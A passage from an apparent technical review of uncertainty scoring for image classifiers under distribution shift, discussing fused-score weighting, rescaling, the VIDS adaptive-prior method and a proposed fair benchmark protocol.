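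Other researchers have tried to make calibration more robust. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) proposes two post-training corrections, Surrogate Adaptive Calibration and Surrogate Temperature Scaling. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method, EUA-Cal, stays well calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Either approach could improve the probabilities that go into a fused score, but better calibration does not show that the scores are weighted correctly.

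### Worst-case weights

A developer can also choose the weights with the best worst-case performance across several situations. In the example, weights of 1 for dropout and 0.8 for the Gaussian process give an AUROC of 0.853 on both clean and shifted images. Compared with the weights fitted on clean images, they lower AUROC by 0.015 on clean images and raise it by 0.111 on shifted ones.

The worst-case weights protect only against the situations on the developer's list. If a different shift made the Gaussian process useless and left dropout unchanged, these weights would give an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.843 for the weights fitted on clean images. The method also needs labelled examples of each situation, or at least a believable simulation. Data from several hospitals or cameras are better than invented corruptions because the differences between them are real.

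### Rescaling on new images

Unlabelled images are often easy to collect once a system is in use. With enough of them, the developer can recompute each score's mean and standard deviation. This would fully repair the scaling failure in the example and restore the AUROC to 0.868.

Rescaling can also make things worse. If a score separates errors from correct predictions well, it spreads out when errors become more common, because more images have scores far from those of the correct predictions. In the weights example, when wrong predictions rise from 4% to 20%, the standard deviation of the Gaussian-process score over all images rises from about 1.00 to 1.28. Rescaling then shrinks the score as if only its units had changed, which lowers the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.710. We cannot tell from the new images alone whether a score has spread out because of the camera or because of the errors.

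Rescaling also hides a general rise in uncertainty. If every image becomes harder, every score may rise, and the system should detect this. But rescaling returns the average score to its usual level, so the system rejects about the same share of images as before. It would be safer to monitor the original scores for such a rise and use the rescaled ones only to rank images.

### A prior that adapts to new inputs

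Slavutsky and Blei change the Bayesian model itself. In an ordinary Bayesian network, the training data determine the posterior over the weights, and a new image does not alter it. Their method, VIDS (Variational Inference under Distribution Shift), lets the prior depend on the new image as well:

$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \propto \prod_y \Bigl[\,p(y \mid x^*, \theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_i, \theta)\Bigr]$$

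Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_{1:N}$ for the training images and $x^*$ for the new one. The product runs over every possible label, not just the right one. With two classes, the new image therefore contributes a factor of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one class. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so the prior favours weights that give $p = 0.5$ over weights that give $p = 0.99$ by a factor of about 25. If the image resembles many training images, their labels outweigh this effect. If it does not, the effect can be large and make the prediction less certain.

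An ordinary posterior can also give higher uncertainty for unfamiliar images, as the Laplace variance did for the image with an unfamiliar second feature. VIDS adds the assumption that an unlabelled image should change which weights are plausible.

Computing a new posterior for every image would take too long, so VIDS trains a second network to do it. This network takes the average features of the training images and the features of the new image, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights. The feature extractor is already trained and stays fixed, so feature collapse is still a problem.

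The second network needs examples of shift to learn from. Slavutsky and Blei draw small random samples from the training data, because a small sample often differs from the whole by chance. They call each sample a synthetic environment and penalise differences in the loss between environments, much as the hospital method described earlier penalises differences in AUROC. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably be close to the unknown test distribution, as long as the test data contain only kinds of image that appear in training.

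The guarantee can require an enormous number of samples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. A random sample of 20 training images has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of containing exactly 18 corrupted ones, matching the test set's 90%. The experiments used 10 samples in each of 25 training steps, and the most corrupted of those 250 samples would typically have six or seven corrupted images. Any benefit in these tests must therefore come from something other than the guarantee.

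Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with SNGP, DUE and a third distance-based method, DUL. They report calibration for an artificial two-class problem with one input, where they removed the middle of the range from the training data:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.900 | 0.011 |
| DUL | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.880 | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.844 | 0.099 |

On images, VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six experiments, three with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and three with photographs of faces. The paper reports only accuracy for these experiments, so they do not show whether VIDS ranks errors better. The classifier was a small convolutional network, and the comparison did not include dropout. The training sets contained some examples of the kinds of images that dominated the test sets, so the shift changed the proportions of each kind without introducing new ones.

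VIDS might still be useful as one of the scores in a combination. It does not solve the problem of frozen fusion weights, because it adapts only the classifier's weights.

### A test that would be fair to all three views

In a fair experiment, the developer would compute every score from the same trained networks and keep the predicted labels fixed, so that no score could rank higher because of a more accurate classifier. The developer would split the clean held-out images into two parts, using one to fit the scaling and weights and the other to set the thresholds, and would then freeze all of these settings.

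The test images should cover several kinds of shift:

- Corruptions from different families, such as noise, blur and weather, at five strengths each.
- Familiar classes from a new source, such as another hospital or camera.
- New classes that resemble the training classes, and others that look nothing like them.

Results should be reported separately for each kind and strength of corruption. Pooling them would reward a score for recognising corruption rather than classification errors. If a method is allowed to fit its weights on corrupted images, whole families of corruption should be held out for testing, because one type of noise can be very informative about another.

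A comparison under distribution shift should test each score alone as a baseline, including MSP, entropy, dropout, Fisher information and Gaussian-process variance. Researchers should choose the best single score using only the clean images, because choosing it afterwards for each shift would give it an advantage that the fused scores do not have. The fused scores should include an equally weighted sum, a fitted sum, and non-linear rules such as SIRC and U2C. An ensemble with the same running time as the full set of scores would show whether the computation could be used better.

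The experiment should also refit the weights on part of the labelled images from each shift and test them on the rest. This helps identify the cause of a loss, although the refitted score is not a fair competitor. In the invented example, the frozen weights cause the loss, but even the best weights improve very little on the Gaussian process alone.

Measures of error detection should include AUROC and AUGRC. AUROC should also be used to measure how well a score separates images of new classes from images of familiar ones. The experiment should report how many images the frozen threshold accepts and how many of those are misclassified, since a score can rank images well even when the threshold is useless. At least five training runs with different random seeds would show whether a difference is larger than the variation between runs.

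The library by Lafage and colleagues already includes dropout, a Laplace approximation and ensembles. It also provides corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, along with sets of new classes at different distances from ImageNet, and it computes the ranking measures. A developer would have to add the Gaussian-process layer and the fusion rules.

A weighted sum would pass this test if it beat the single score chosen on clean images under most shifts, and was at most slightly worse than that score when there was no shift. The non-linear rules would have to beat the weighted sum by the same standard, using the same labelled images for fitting. If neither method passed consistently across the training runs, it would be simpler to keep one score.
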